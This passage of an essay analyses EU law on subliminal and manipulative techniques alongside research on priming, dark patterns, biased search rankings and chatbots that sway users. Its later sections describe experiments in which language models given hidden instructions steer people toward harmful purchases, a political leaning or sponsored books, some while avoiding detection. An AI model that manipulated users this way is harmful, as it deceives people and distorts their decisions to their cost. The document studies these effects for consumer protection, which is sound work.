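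A narrower dispute concerns the workplace, where researchers prime employees with words or pictures related to achievement. Chen and colleagues (2021) reported an average effect of 0.44 across 34 results. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (2021) questioned whether the field studies could support such claims. Latham, Chen and colleagues (2023) defended them in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*. Few researchers still run experiments that might resolve such disputes. An earlier post on the blog, *Priming MAY Work* (2026), observes that priming studies have largely disappeared from social psychology journals.

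Even if the average were right, it would be weak evidence that primes influence people without their awareness. About 84 per cent of the effects in Dai and colleagues' analysis came from visible primes. Only 38 per cent came from studies that used funnelled debriefing, a series of increasingly specific questions about what participants had noticed or suspected. For the rest, Dai and colleagues assumed that people were probably unaware because the primes were subtle. Some participants may have guessed what the experimenter wanted.

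Part of the confusion arises because "priming" refers to different kinds of effect. In *Priming of Social Distance?*, Pashler, Coburn and Harris (2012) point out that people recognise "nurse" faster after reading "doctor", and that hundreds of laboratories have reproduced effects of this sort. They tried to reproduce effects of priming on social and food judgements and failed. Writers who cite "priming research" in general often wrongly treat the success of the first kind of experiment as evidence for the second.

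### How old experiments reach AI ethics

In *Ethical guidelines for designing, developing, and deploying AI negotiation agents* (*Group Decision and Negotiation*, 2026), Smolinski and colleagues worry that AI agents could exploit people through unconscious priming far more precisely than human negotiators can. They cite the 1996 experiments by Bargh and colleagues as evidence. Replication Index points out in an August 2026 critique that the paper doesn't mention the failed replication.

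The evidence for priming behind those guidelines traces back to two groups of 30 students, though a reader would reasonably assume that priming is an established technique which AI will make more powerful. Literature reviews can also make a technique seem better established than it is. Zhong and colleagues listed conceptual priming among the most common subliminal techniques because publications often mentioned it, but frequent mentions show only that researchers found the idea interesting.

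Replication Index questions why an AI negotiator would need subliminal influence when it could flatter people, create urgency, stress some facts over others or learn which arguments appeal to a particular person. These tactics are all plausible, and none depends on Bargh's results, so Replication Index does not conclude that AI negotiators are harmless.

Replication Index then says this kind of persuasion works with the target's awareness, which is only partly true. A borrower who misses the loan chatbot's bias may count as subliminally influenced on the broad reading, even though no priming is involved. Priming experiments are poor evidence for the danger, as the critique argues, but it has not shown that the danger falls outside the legal category.

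### Is a hidden message capable of influencing behaviour?

The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques, such as flashed text and masked speech, are the techniques with the least evidence of changing what people choose. A company caught flashing "Borrow now" in a video could cite this research to argue that the message could not have influenced anyone. An authority would struggle to rebut that with published studies alone. A masked word that makes people name a colour 40 milliseconds faster does literally influence their behaviour, but it doesn't change a decision.

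The research on brands supports at most a small average effect, which may be zero. Small effects can still matter when many people see the message. If a flashed logo raised the share of borrowers choosing a loan from 47 to 53 per cent, about 6 in every 100 would have chosen differently, and the extra cost to each of them could be €19,000, as in the earlier example of a ruinous loan. But nobody has shown such an effect on a decision of that kind, and the experiments so far have been too small to detect one reliably even for soft drinks.

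Even a short-lived effect could matter on a screen, where the same company can control both the flash and the moment when the "accept" button appears. In a cinema, a logo that influences people for five seconds is useless if they won't reach a shop for an hour. Muscarella and colleagues also mention a study by Capa and colleagues in which hidden words about studying affected students' effort for 25 minutes, but only when visible positive words had accompanied them. The brand experiments measured choices within minutes, so they don't show whether the flash would affect a borrower who waits until the next day to decide.

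The need for an existing motive also protects people less than it might seem to. The drink experiments suggest that a hidden message can at most tip people towards one way of getting something they already want. Someone who asks a chatbot how to clear a debt already wants money, so tipping them from a bank loan to a much more expensive one could still be a material distortion. But people tend to be more careful about a loan than about a drink, and the effect of the warning in Verwijmeren and colleagues' experiment suggests that caution helps people resist.

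For a chatbot that only writes text, the relevant finding is the failure to replicate behavioural priming with visible words. An authority could not safely assume that scattering words like "freedom" and "relief" through an answer makes people borrow. It would need an experiment on that chatbot, with enough participants and a preregistered analysis. The replication failure does not apply to information a chatbot leaves out, since omissions had a large effect in Gehlbach and colleagues' experiment on merging schools.

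## What does research on dark patterns add?

Researchers who study dark patterns find that designs in plain view, such as a pre-ticked box or a "decline" option behind an extra click, can produce large changes in what people choose, while researchers who flash words at people struggle to change their choices. A dark pattern is an interface design that pushes users into choices they would not otherwise make. The definition in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) also requires that the designers knowingly confuse users, make it difficult for them to express their real preferences, or manipulate them into doing something. Neither definition depends on whether users see the design.

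### A sign-up page in three versions

Luguri and Strahilevitz asked a representative sample of American adults about privacy, then offered them a plan to protect their data and monitor their credit history. The plan was free for six months, with a monthly fee after that. Participants learned only afterwards that the offer was fictitious. Each person saw one of three sign-up designs, chosen at random.

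| Design | What people had to do to refuse | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Click "Decline" instead of "Accept" | 11.3% |
| Mild | Click "Other options" instead of a recommended "Accept" button, then choose a statement that they did not want to protect their data, and give a reason | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | Do all of this, then wait through screens about identity theft and answer a confusingly worded question | 41.9% |

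People were randomly assigned to a design, so the neutral group shows roughly what the others would have done without the dark patterns. Of every 100 people who saw the mild design, about 14 or 15 accepted a plan they would otherwise have refused. An experiment would need about 220 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this effect, compared with about 2,250 for the average effect of subliminal advertising. People were about as likely to accept the plan at $8.99 a month as at $2.99.

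The aggressive design made people angrier, and more of them abandoned the survey. The mild design had no clear effect on either, so a company could double its sign-ups without making people much angrier. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild design. An authority that applies the AI Act's benchmark, the average member of the affected group, could therefore judge the same page differently depending on who uses it.

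People may have noticed the word "recommended" and not minded it, so the lack of anger doesn't show that they missed the mild dark patterns. Measuring anger also underestimates awareness of the aggressive design, because anyone who accepted on the first screen never reached the later obstacles.

A second experiment compared individual dark patterns. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. For example, moving the payment terms into less prominent print raised acceptance from about 15 to 30 per cent. Loaded language and claims that many others had signed up worked moderately well, while messages urging people to act immediately had no detectable effect.

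The most effective dark patterns work in different ways. Small print works only on people who miss it or don't take it in, while obstruction works even though people can hardly fail to notice that they have to click through three extra screens. An acceptance rate can't distinguish between the two, so experimenters also need to measure whether people noticed the trick.

### How many people notice?

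In *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them*, Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues (2020) first checked how common dark patterns are. They used 240 popular free Android apps for ten minutes each and recorded the screen. Two researchers went through the 40 hours of video together. They found at least one dark pattern in 95 per cent of the apps, and an average of at least seven per app.

In an online experiment, 589 people watched recordings of apps containing dark patterns and reported whether they had noticed any malicious design. About 55 per cent said no, 20 per cent were unsure and 25 per cent said yes. People did better after the researchers explained what dark patterns were.

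These figures probably overstate how much people failed to see. "Malicious" is a strong word, and someone who sees a pre-ticked box may consider it normal. That person has noticed the stimulus but not its purpose, so the influence is subliminal only in the broad sense. People watching a recording also have no money at stake. To calculate the sensitivity measure d′, researchers would also need to know how often viewers report malicious design in apps that have none.

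### Biased search results

Epstein and Robertson measured influence and noticing in the same people. Their 2015 paper, *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*, reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. It is the published version of the search-ranking research that Bermúdez and colleagues cite in support of their Broad Definition. The basic procedure was as follows:

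1. Participants read short descriptions of two candidates and said whom they would vote for.
2. They spent up to 15 minutes researching the candidates with a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, but the order favoured one candidate, the other or neither.
3. They said again whom they would vote for.
4. They answered a question about whether anything in the search results had bothered them, and could explain in their own words.

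The researchers summarised the effect as "vote manipulation power":

VMP = (votes for the favoured candidate after the search − votes before) / votes before

If 50 people in 100 support the favoured candidate before searching and 60 afterwards, VMP is 20 per cent, although support has risen by only 10 percentage points. In the fourth experiment, 2,100 Americans researched an Australian election, and VMP was 37.1 per cent. That would take a candidate from 50 votes in 100 to almost 69.

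In that experiment, only 8.6 per cent of those who saw a biased ranking mentioned bias. Epstein and Robertson also disguised biased rankings by moving one result that favoured the other candidate near the top. In one small experiment with a disguised ranking, nobody mentioned bias.

The researchers avoided asking directly about bias because the question might have prompted people to report it. This made their measure of awareness less sensitive, since someone who saw that the top results all praised one candidate but wasn't bothered would have counted as unaware. The 8.6 per cent therefore better represents the share who complained about bias than the share who could have detected it.

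Americans with no stake in an Australian election may also be unusually easy to sway. When Epstein and Robertson tested real voters during India's 2014 election, VMP fell to about 11 per cent. Participants also stated their preferences straight after searching, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts.

Replications have given mixed results. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) repeated the American experiment and got a VMP of 39.0 per cent, very close to the original. But *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021), a preregistered experiment by a different team, found no effect of ranking. Participants with mild opinions on debated topics saw a balanced set of results in one of several orders, and their attitudes changed by similar amounts whichever side came first. An exploratory analysis suggested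 that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the pages they read.

If so, a biased ranking works by determining what people read, and may have little effect when they read everything. Chatbot users often do read the whole answer, so what the loan chatbot leaves out could matter more than which loan it names first. Gehlbach and colleagues' results on omission also suggest this, but it is only a hypothesis for chatbots because none of these researchers tested one.

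### Does noticing protect people?

Research on interfaces gives some reason to doubt that people who notice an influence can resist it. The broad reading suggests that they can, because it treats unawareness as the problem. *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 406 people, who were shown examples of interfaces. About 59 per cent recognised at least five of nine dark patterns. Respondents generally knew that such designs could influence them, but the researchers concluded that this awareness did not enable them to resist.

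Later papers often repeat the conclusion of Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues' survey. *From Awareness to Action* (2023), for instance, cites it as a reason to give users tools that change a manipulative page as well as warnings about it. But the survey shows only that many people who recognise dark patterns expect to give in to them, which is weaker evidence than an observed choice. Such self-reports can be wrong, as when the volunteers who listened to mislabelled self-help tapes reported an influence that wasn't there.

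Epstein and Robertson did record choices. In their fourth experiment, VMP was 45.0 per cent among the 120 people who mentioned the bias and 36.3 per cent among the rest. Noticing the bias didn't make people immune to it, but we can't conclude that it made them more suggestible, because they weren't randomly assigned to notice. People who read more of the slanted pages had more opportunity both to spot the bias and to be persuaded.

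Randomly assigned warnings avoid this problem. In the 2017 experiments, an alert that the ranking was biased reduced VMP from 39.0 to 22.1 per cent, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 13.8 per cent, about a third of the original effect. People who saw alerts also spent more time on lower-ranked results. Only a ranking that alternated between the candidates removed the effect completely.

This is the best of the evidence, and it supports a weaker claim than the one in the survey's title. Knowing about the bias helped a good deal, but some influence remained. The averages don't show whether it remained in people who understood the alert or only in those who ignored it.

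*Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Dark Patterns?*, by Strahilevitz and three colleagues, tested whether motivation protects people. The project grew out of Luguri and Strahilevitz's earlier work, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*. The researchers told participants to choose the most private settings they could on a video-streaming site. Obstruction, pre-selected options and confusing wording still led many of them to give up personal information. Indifference can't explain the result, because participants were trying to protect their privacy. But they didn't necessarily recognise the tricks, and some may have misunderstood a confusing question without realising it was confusing.

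Some people who notice a dark pattern may also accept it deliberately. *From Awareness to Action* describes a model by Maier and Harr in which users form an impression of a design, assess it, weigh its convenience against the manipulation, and then accept or reject it. Someone who sees that a site is hiding the "reject cookies" button may decide that finding it isn't worth 20 seconds, which is hardly a failure of self-control. Convenience is a much less plausible explanation when someone knowingly accepts €19,000 in extra loan costs.

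So people can notice manipulation and still not resist it, but nobody has established how often this happens, particularly when the stakes are high. A better experiment would randomly assign people to a neutral chatbot, a manipulative one, or the manipulative one with a disclosure of its bias, and check whether the third group understood the disclosure. Suppose 30 per cent choose the company's loan with the neutral chatbot, 50 per cent with the manipulative one and 40 per cent when the bias is disclosed. The disclosure has halved the effect. If nearly everyone in the third group could explain the bias when asked, most of the remaining effect must have occurred in people who knew about it.

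Evidence that people noticed a chatbot's technique would therefore not clear the chatbot under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act. It would undermine the claim that the technique was subliminal, at least for the people who understood its influence, but an authority could still argue that the technique was manipulative, as recital 29 allows.

### Dark patterns under current EU law

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits online platforms from designing or running an interface in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban applies whether or not users are aware of the influence. Recital 67 calls such designs dark patterns and includes those that distort decisions "either on purpose or in effect". Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (July 2025) noted that the term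 had no official legal definition beyond online platforms.

Article 25 of the DSA has two large gaps. It does not apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers, so it excludes much of what companies do to sell things. It also applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which store information for their users and spread it to the public. A chatbot that answers one person in private may not be a platform. Classifying a chatbot as a very large search engine would not by itself bring it under Article 25, because the DSA treats search engines separately from platforms.

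The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act connect the two laws by stating that dark patterns can be an example of manipulative or deceptive techniques under Article 5(1)(a). The guidelines don't class dark patterns as subliminal, which makes sense for designs that people can see. Researchers have begun to build benchmarks that test for dark patterns in the wording of chatbots' answers.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

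On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), that would close most of these gaps for dealings between businesses and consumers. Before it can become law, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text, and they may change it. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

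The proposal would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive but keep its substance. References to the directive in other EU laws would point to the new regulation instead. The consumer-law concepts that the Commission borrowed to interpret the AI Act, such as the average consumer, would therefore largely remain.

The proposal defines dark patterns through a general ban and a list. Article 10(1), as quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would ban traders from designing, organising or operating interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. As in the current directive, a likely effect would be enough to breach it.

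An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Ten of its 62 entries are dark patterns, according to Dolejš's Czech trade-press article *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. They include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and making a highlighted option look like the only one. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) adds fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

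The general ban doesn't mention the user's awareness. Awareness matters indirectly for deception, because people who recognise a lie aren't deceived by it, but an interface can manipulate people or distort their behaviour even while they notice it happening. Nagging, one of the listed practices, is hard to miss. An authority also wouldn't have to show that a listed practice works. This helps the authority because Luguri and Strahilevitz found no effect from messages urging people to act immediately, which are closely related to false scarcity.

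Nor does Article 10(1) mention significant harm, so it might cover steering that costs a user too little to breach the AI Act.

### Would it cover chatbots and AI agents?

A company's chatbot is plausibly an online interface, and the general ban does not depend on the technology behind it. It is less clear whether choosing which facts to put in an answer counts as designing or operating an interface. A chatbot that asks "Are you sure?" each time someone declines a loan is much like a nagging pop-up, but one that describes the company's loan more warmly has no obvious counterpart in the examples from the list. The Commission could add dark patterns to the list without the full legislative process, and might do so for chatbots.

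Article 17 mentions chatbots more directly, recognising that certain interactions with AI can encourage compulsive use, as autoplay and endless scrolling can. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A chatbot that manipulates people into staying in a conversation could therefore break the rules without selling them anything.

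For addictive features, though, companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies have tested for how well they hold attention. The Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. The research on noticing partly supports the objection. An off switch is most useful to people who recognise the problem and act on it, and the evidence is mixed on whether recognising it leads people to act.

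Article 26 sets separate rules for AI agents, defined as software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as buying something, without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, explains that consumers would choose whether to confirm all, some or none of their purchases. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer had chosen.

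Awareness does matter here, because the rule is based on the assumption that consumers can decide better when they know about a conflict of interest. The search experiments suggest that disclosing the conflict would reduce the influence without eliminating it. The confirmation step also gives consumers a chance to refuse, but someone who has let an agent do the shopping may approve its suggestion without much thought.

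The rule would not help the debtor in the loan example. A chatbot that only recommends a loan and leaves the user to sign does not conclude a contract, and Article 26 excludes financial services in any case. The general ban on manipulative interfaces would probably apply, since the Commission intends it to absorb an existing rule on selling financial services online. An authority would then have to show that the chatbot's answers were likely to manipulate borrowers, because it could not rely on a specific duty to disclose the conflict of interest.

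## Do people notice when a language model influences them?

Since 2023, several teams have used language models to sway people and then tried to find out whether those people noticed. The participants could read every word, so these experiments apply to the broad reading of "subliminal", not the narrow one. Asking people whether they noticed an attempt to influence them often doesn't show whether they knew how it worked or how it affected them.

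### Writing assistants with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a thousand had a writing assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Whenever they paused, it offered a continuation they could accept word by word. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad. A control group wrote without an assistant.

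People who wrote with an assistant that took a side were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that side in their posts. They may have done so out of laziness rather than because their opinions had changed, so the researchers later asked everyone, "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" Of the control group, 35 per cent said yes, compared with 45 per cent of those whose assistant had praised social media. The two assistants shifted opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations.

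The researchers measured awareness by asking people how strongly they agreed with two statements, on a five-point scale. The first was "The writing assistant's suggestions were reasonable and balanced". Only 10 per cent noticed an imbalance when the assistant's suggestions matched their opinion, and 30 per cent when they didn't. The second was "The writing assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument". About 34 per cent agreed when the suggestions matched their opinion, and about 20 per cent when they didn't.

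Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of the assistant's opinion and of its influence. The first statement is a poor test of this because it combines two claims, that the suggestions were reasonable and that they were balanced. Someone who noticed that every suggestion praised social media but still found the suggestions reasonable had no good answer. Nobody used a balanced assistant, so we also don't know how many people would have called one unbalanced.

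The bigger problem with the claim about influence is that most of the people who denied being influenced may have been right. If the assistant raised the share of favourable answers from 35 to 45 per cent, it may have changed the answer of only one person in ten, and between two and three in ten said it had inspired or changed their thinking. Some of those who denied being influenced were probably wrong, since the assistant changed what people wrote more than what they later said they believed. But researchers can't tell from group averages which people the assistant influenced, so they can't say who failed to notice.

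### When a warning doesn't help

In March 2026 Williams-Ceci and colleagues built on this work, reporting two experiments in which more than 2,500 people in total wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those with a biased assistant moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", the same ambiguous phrase as before.

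Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted their views, so copying the assistant's words can't fully explain the shift. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than the same arguments in a fixed list. This may be because a suggestion arrives just as the writer is deciding what to say.

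The team also told some participants about the bias. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, but "nothing helped". Science News compares the warning to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, while Scientific American describes a warning about misinformation. Someone could heed either warning by checking the facts and still absorb a one-sided selection of true facts. A warning that doesn't eliminate an effect may still reduce it, as alerts about biased rankings did in the search engine experiments.

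If people understood the warning and were still influenced just as much, this would count against calling the influence subliminal, at least if unawareness matters only when awareness would have changed the decision. The influence could still be manipulative under recital 29 of the AI Act.

### Chatbots with a hidden leaning

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) let 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk freely with a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, people learned about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In the other, they played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, schools, welfare and veterans' services, and could revise their budget after discussing it with the chatbot.

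Participants' budgets moved towards the chatbot's politics, even when these clashed with their own. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut the share for public safety by an average of 6.6 percentage points and raised the share for schools by 5.0. Democrats who talked to the conservative one cut the share for schools by 5.7 points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Opinions on the obscure topics often moved too. However, on topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot made participants from both parties more liberal, and the liberal one had no detectable further effect. A control labelled neutral can therefore be slanted.

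After both tasks, participants said whether they felt that the AI models "were biased in any way", choosing one of four answers from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Of those who used a biased chatbot, 54 per cent chose "likely yes" or "definitely yes", and Fisher and colleagues classed them as having correctly detected the bias. But the question didn't ask which way the chatbot leaned, so someone who took a conservative chatbot for a liberal one counted as correct, as did anyone who assumes that all AI is biased. Because participants were asked only at the end, their answers can't show in which task they noticed bias.

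The 54 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the neutral group said yes. The sensitivity measure d′ would be about 0.62, well above chance, if 30 per cent of them did, but only 0.10 if 50 per cent did.

People who reported bias were swayed about as much as those who didn't. This is weak evidence that noticing bias gives no protection. Only 188 people had a biased chatbot, and dividing them by party, by the chatbot's leaning and by whether they noticed the bias leaves about two dozen in each group. The researchers acknowledge that they could easily have missed a difference. They also didn't randomly assign who would notice the bias, so people who noticed may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

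Their analysis of the conversations helps explain why the bias was hard to spot. All three chatbots used broadly the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but they emphasised different things. The conservative chatbot, for instance, focused on security and the liberal one on fairness. A user watching for pressure tactics or tricks would have found about as many in the neutral chatbot as in the other two.

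Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested chatbots with a hidden goal instead of a political leaning. Their 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap tracker with a costly subscription. People rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One chatbot tried to help, another had instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions and a list of psychological tactics.

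In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases with either manipulative chatbot. With the helpful one, they switched in 28 per cent of cases according to the paper's results section, or 36 per cent according to its abstract. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were about 42 per cent with the manipulative chatbots and 13 per cent with the helpful one. The list of tactics made hardly any difference to how often people switched.

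Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had noticed a hidden motive. They infer that most had not, because most rated the manipulative chatbots as helpful. But people can find a chatbot helpful and still suspect its motive, as they might with a shop assistant who earns commission. Some participants may have been suspicious, since in the financial scenarios 98 per cent found the honest chatbot helpful, compared with 87 per cent for the one with a hidden goal and 79 per cent for the one that also had manipulative tactics.

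Unprompted comments are better evidence. In the financial scenarios, nobody who used the honest chatbot mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 per cent of those whose chatbot had only a hidden goal and 29 per cent of those whose chatbot also had tactics. These are minimum figures, because people can notice something without writing it down. Each group had only about 39 people, so the difference between 13 and 29 per cent is roughly six people. If the difference is real, the textbook tactics made the chatbot's ulterior motive easier to notice without making the chatbot more effective.

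### A chatbot that promotes books

In the experiments so far, people stated opinions or made imaginary choices. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, instead let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book they expected to receive. Participants used a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a random choice would be sponsored 20 per cent of the time.

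Afterwards, participants answered yes or no to the question "Did you notice any bias in the AI shopping assistant recommendations?", or to the same question about the search interface. Those who said yes then selected the books that the assistant or interface seemed to favour.

| Version | How it treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Put them at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% |
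| Chatbot, placement only | Listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot, undisclosed persuasion | Promoted them strongly without saying so | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot, disclosed persuasion | Promoted them strongly, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | Promoted them subtly, with instructions to avoid detection | 40.7% | 14.6% |

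Listing the sponsored book first made little difference, but the descriptions mattered far more. The persuasive chatbot wrote, on average, 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, which it often described flatly or with caveats. Those flat descriptions and caveats were the two best predictors of a sponsored choice, although the researchers did not vary them at random. A loan chatbot might therefore gain more by playing down the bank's offer than by naming its owner's loan first.

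Salvi and colleagues report that "detection accuracy" was below 10 per cent when the chatbot hid its intent. This figure mainly reflects how few people reported bias, because the researchers gave a score of zero to everyone who reported none, without asking them to pick a book. It doesn't show that people did worse than guessing, which would have averaged about 20 per cent if everyone had picked one of five books at random. Those who did report bias were usually right. Of the books they named, 80 per cent were sponsored in the undisclosed version and 68 per cent in the concealed one. Asking everyone to pick a book would have shown whether the people who reported no bias also had some idea which books were sponsored.

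The word "bias" in the question is also a problem. In the disclosed version, the researchers warned everyone that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books on the screen, yet only 40 per cent reported bias. Some people may have ignored the warning, and others may not regard openly labelled promotion as bias. In either case, most people who were told about the promotion answered "no", so the same answer from people who were not told is poor evidence that they were unaware of it.

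With that caution, we can compare influence and awareness on the same scale, using the placement-only chatbot as the baseline. Participants' answers about bias distinguish the undisclosed persuader from the baseline with a d′ of about 0.48, while their choices of book do so with a d′ of 0.90. For the concealed version, the figures are about 0.19 and 0.38. In both cases, people's choices carried more information about which chatbot they had used than their answers did. We would expect this if the chatbots influenced people more than people noticed, but a vague question about bias would produce the same gap.

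Some participants may well have noticed the bias in the concealed version. It raised reports of bias by 4 percentage points over the baseline, which was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from about −2 to 10 points.

The warning and labels lowered sponsored choices from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, a difference that was not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that such labels are not enough to protect people. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the disclosure may have removed nearly half of the persuasive chatbot's 34-point advantage over mere placement, or none of it. Even a 15-point fall would not bring people back to choosing as they would without persuasion.

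The stakes were low. Sponsored books were on average as good as the others, so the steering did participants no obvious harm. People may examine a loan more carefully than they would a novel.

### Open persuasion

A language model can also change people's minds without hiding anything. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models, which argued for a position. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The most effective methods worked mostly by getting the model to include more information in its answers.

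*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a 2025 paper by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West, describes an experiment in which 900 people each debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and politics, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing more with it were 81 per cent higher than with a human debater. Personal details helped in this experiment, while Hackenburg and colleagues found little benefit from them.

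People in a debate know that the other side is arguing. A person who reads five relevant facts and changes their mind may be able to name the fact that convinced them. The size of an effect doesn't show whether people were aware of it, so these results are not evidence of a subliminal technique. In the book experiment, instructing the persuasive chatbot to avoid detection reduced its advantage over placement alone from 34 percentage points to 14.

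Open persuasion can still break the law in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A chatbot that persuades people with false figures may be deceptive under Article 5(1)(a). Persuasion can also be only partly open. In the debate experiment, a debater could know that the opponent was arguing without knowing that it had chosen its arguments to suit the debater's age and politics.

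### Knowing that it is an AI

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) tested whether labeling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. In the study, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI had written the message, others were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved.

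*Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) examines the same issue using short statements about men and women, half of which are biased and come from Google's autocomplete. The researchers measure whether people agree less with a statement, or respond at a different speed, when they know it may come from an AI.

People can learn the source from such labels, but not its aims. In the experiments with partisan chatbots, hidden incentives and promoted books, everyone who used a chatbot knew that it was an AI, but they could still be unaware that it favoured conservatives, a bad fitness tracker or a particular novel. A label may even backfire if people think machines are neutral, although none of these experiments tested that.

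EU law now requires chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. A lender can comply without telling borrowers that its chatbot favours the lender's own loans. A "Sponsored" label would disclose that preference, but not that the chatbot will attach caveats to every other offer.

### Which kind of unawareness?

The evidence is strongest for the first clause of the broad reading, that people are unaware of the influence attempt. In experiments where the chatbot had a political leaning, a hidden incentive or a book to promote, many people did not report it. But people may notice steering without reporting it, and none of these experiments combined an unsteered comparison group with a specific question that every participant had to answer, such as "Which loan did the chatbot favour?"

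The only direct evidence on whether people are unaware of the effects comes from asking them if a writing assistant changed their thinking, and individual answers can't be checked. Another approach is to tell people what influenced them and let them reconsider. In the book experiment, participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. Salvi and colleagues then told them which books were sponsored and let them decide again. Among participants exposed to undisclosed persuasion, the share who kept their book fell from about 38 to 32 per cent, so roughly one in seven of those who had wanted their book gave it up.

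Keeping the book does not show that the other six would have chosen it anyway, because they could only take the dollar, not pick another book, and a book they had been persuaded to like might still be worth more than a dollar to them. The fall was also about 5 points among people who had seen the warning and labels from the start. Either the debriefing taught them something that the labels had not, or some people give up a book when they hear that they were in an experiment on manipulation.

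Researchers have hardly tested the remaining clause, unawareness of how the influence works. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how people respond to dark patterns in chatbots' replies, gives some idea of what people might miss. Participants often became alarmed when a chatbot brought up their private life unprompted, and some grew suspicious of exaggerated praise. But many saw friendliness, agreement and padding without recognising them as techniques, because they thought chatbots normally behave that way.

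Two recent experiments address the clause more directly. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a persuasive chatbot secretly received data on participants' heart rates and pupils. Each person had one conversation with this sensing and one without, then learned about it and had two more. The sensing was off in one of the later conversations, although people knew the chatbot could do it. This design, like the mislabelled self-help tapes, helps separate the effect of a technique from the effect of believing in it.

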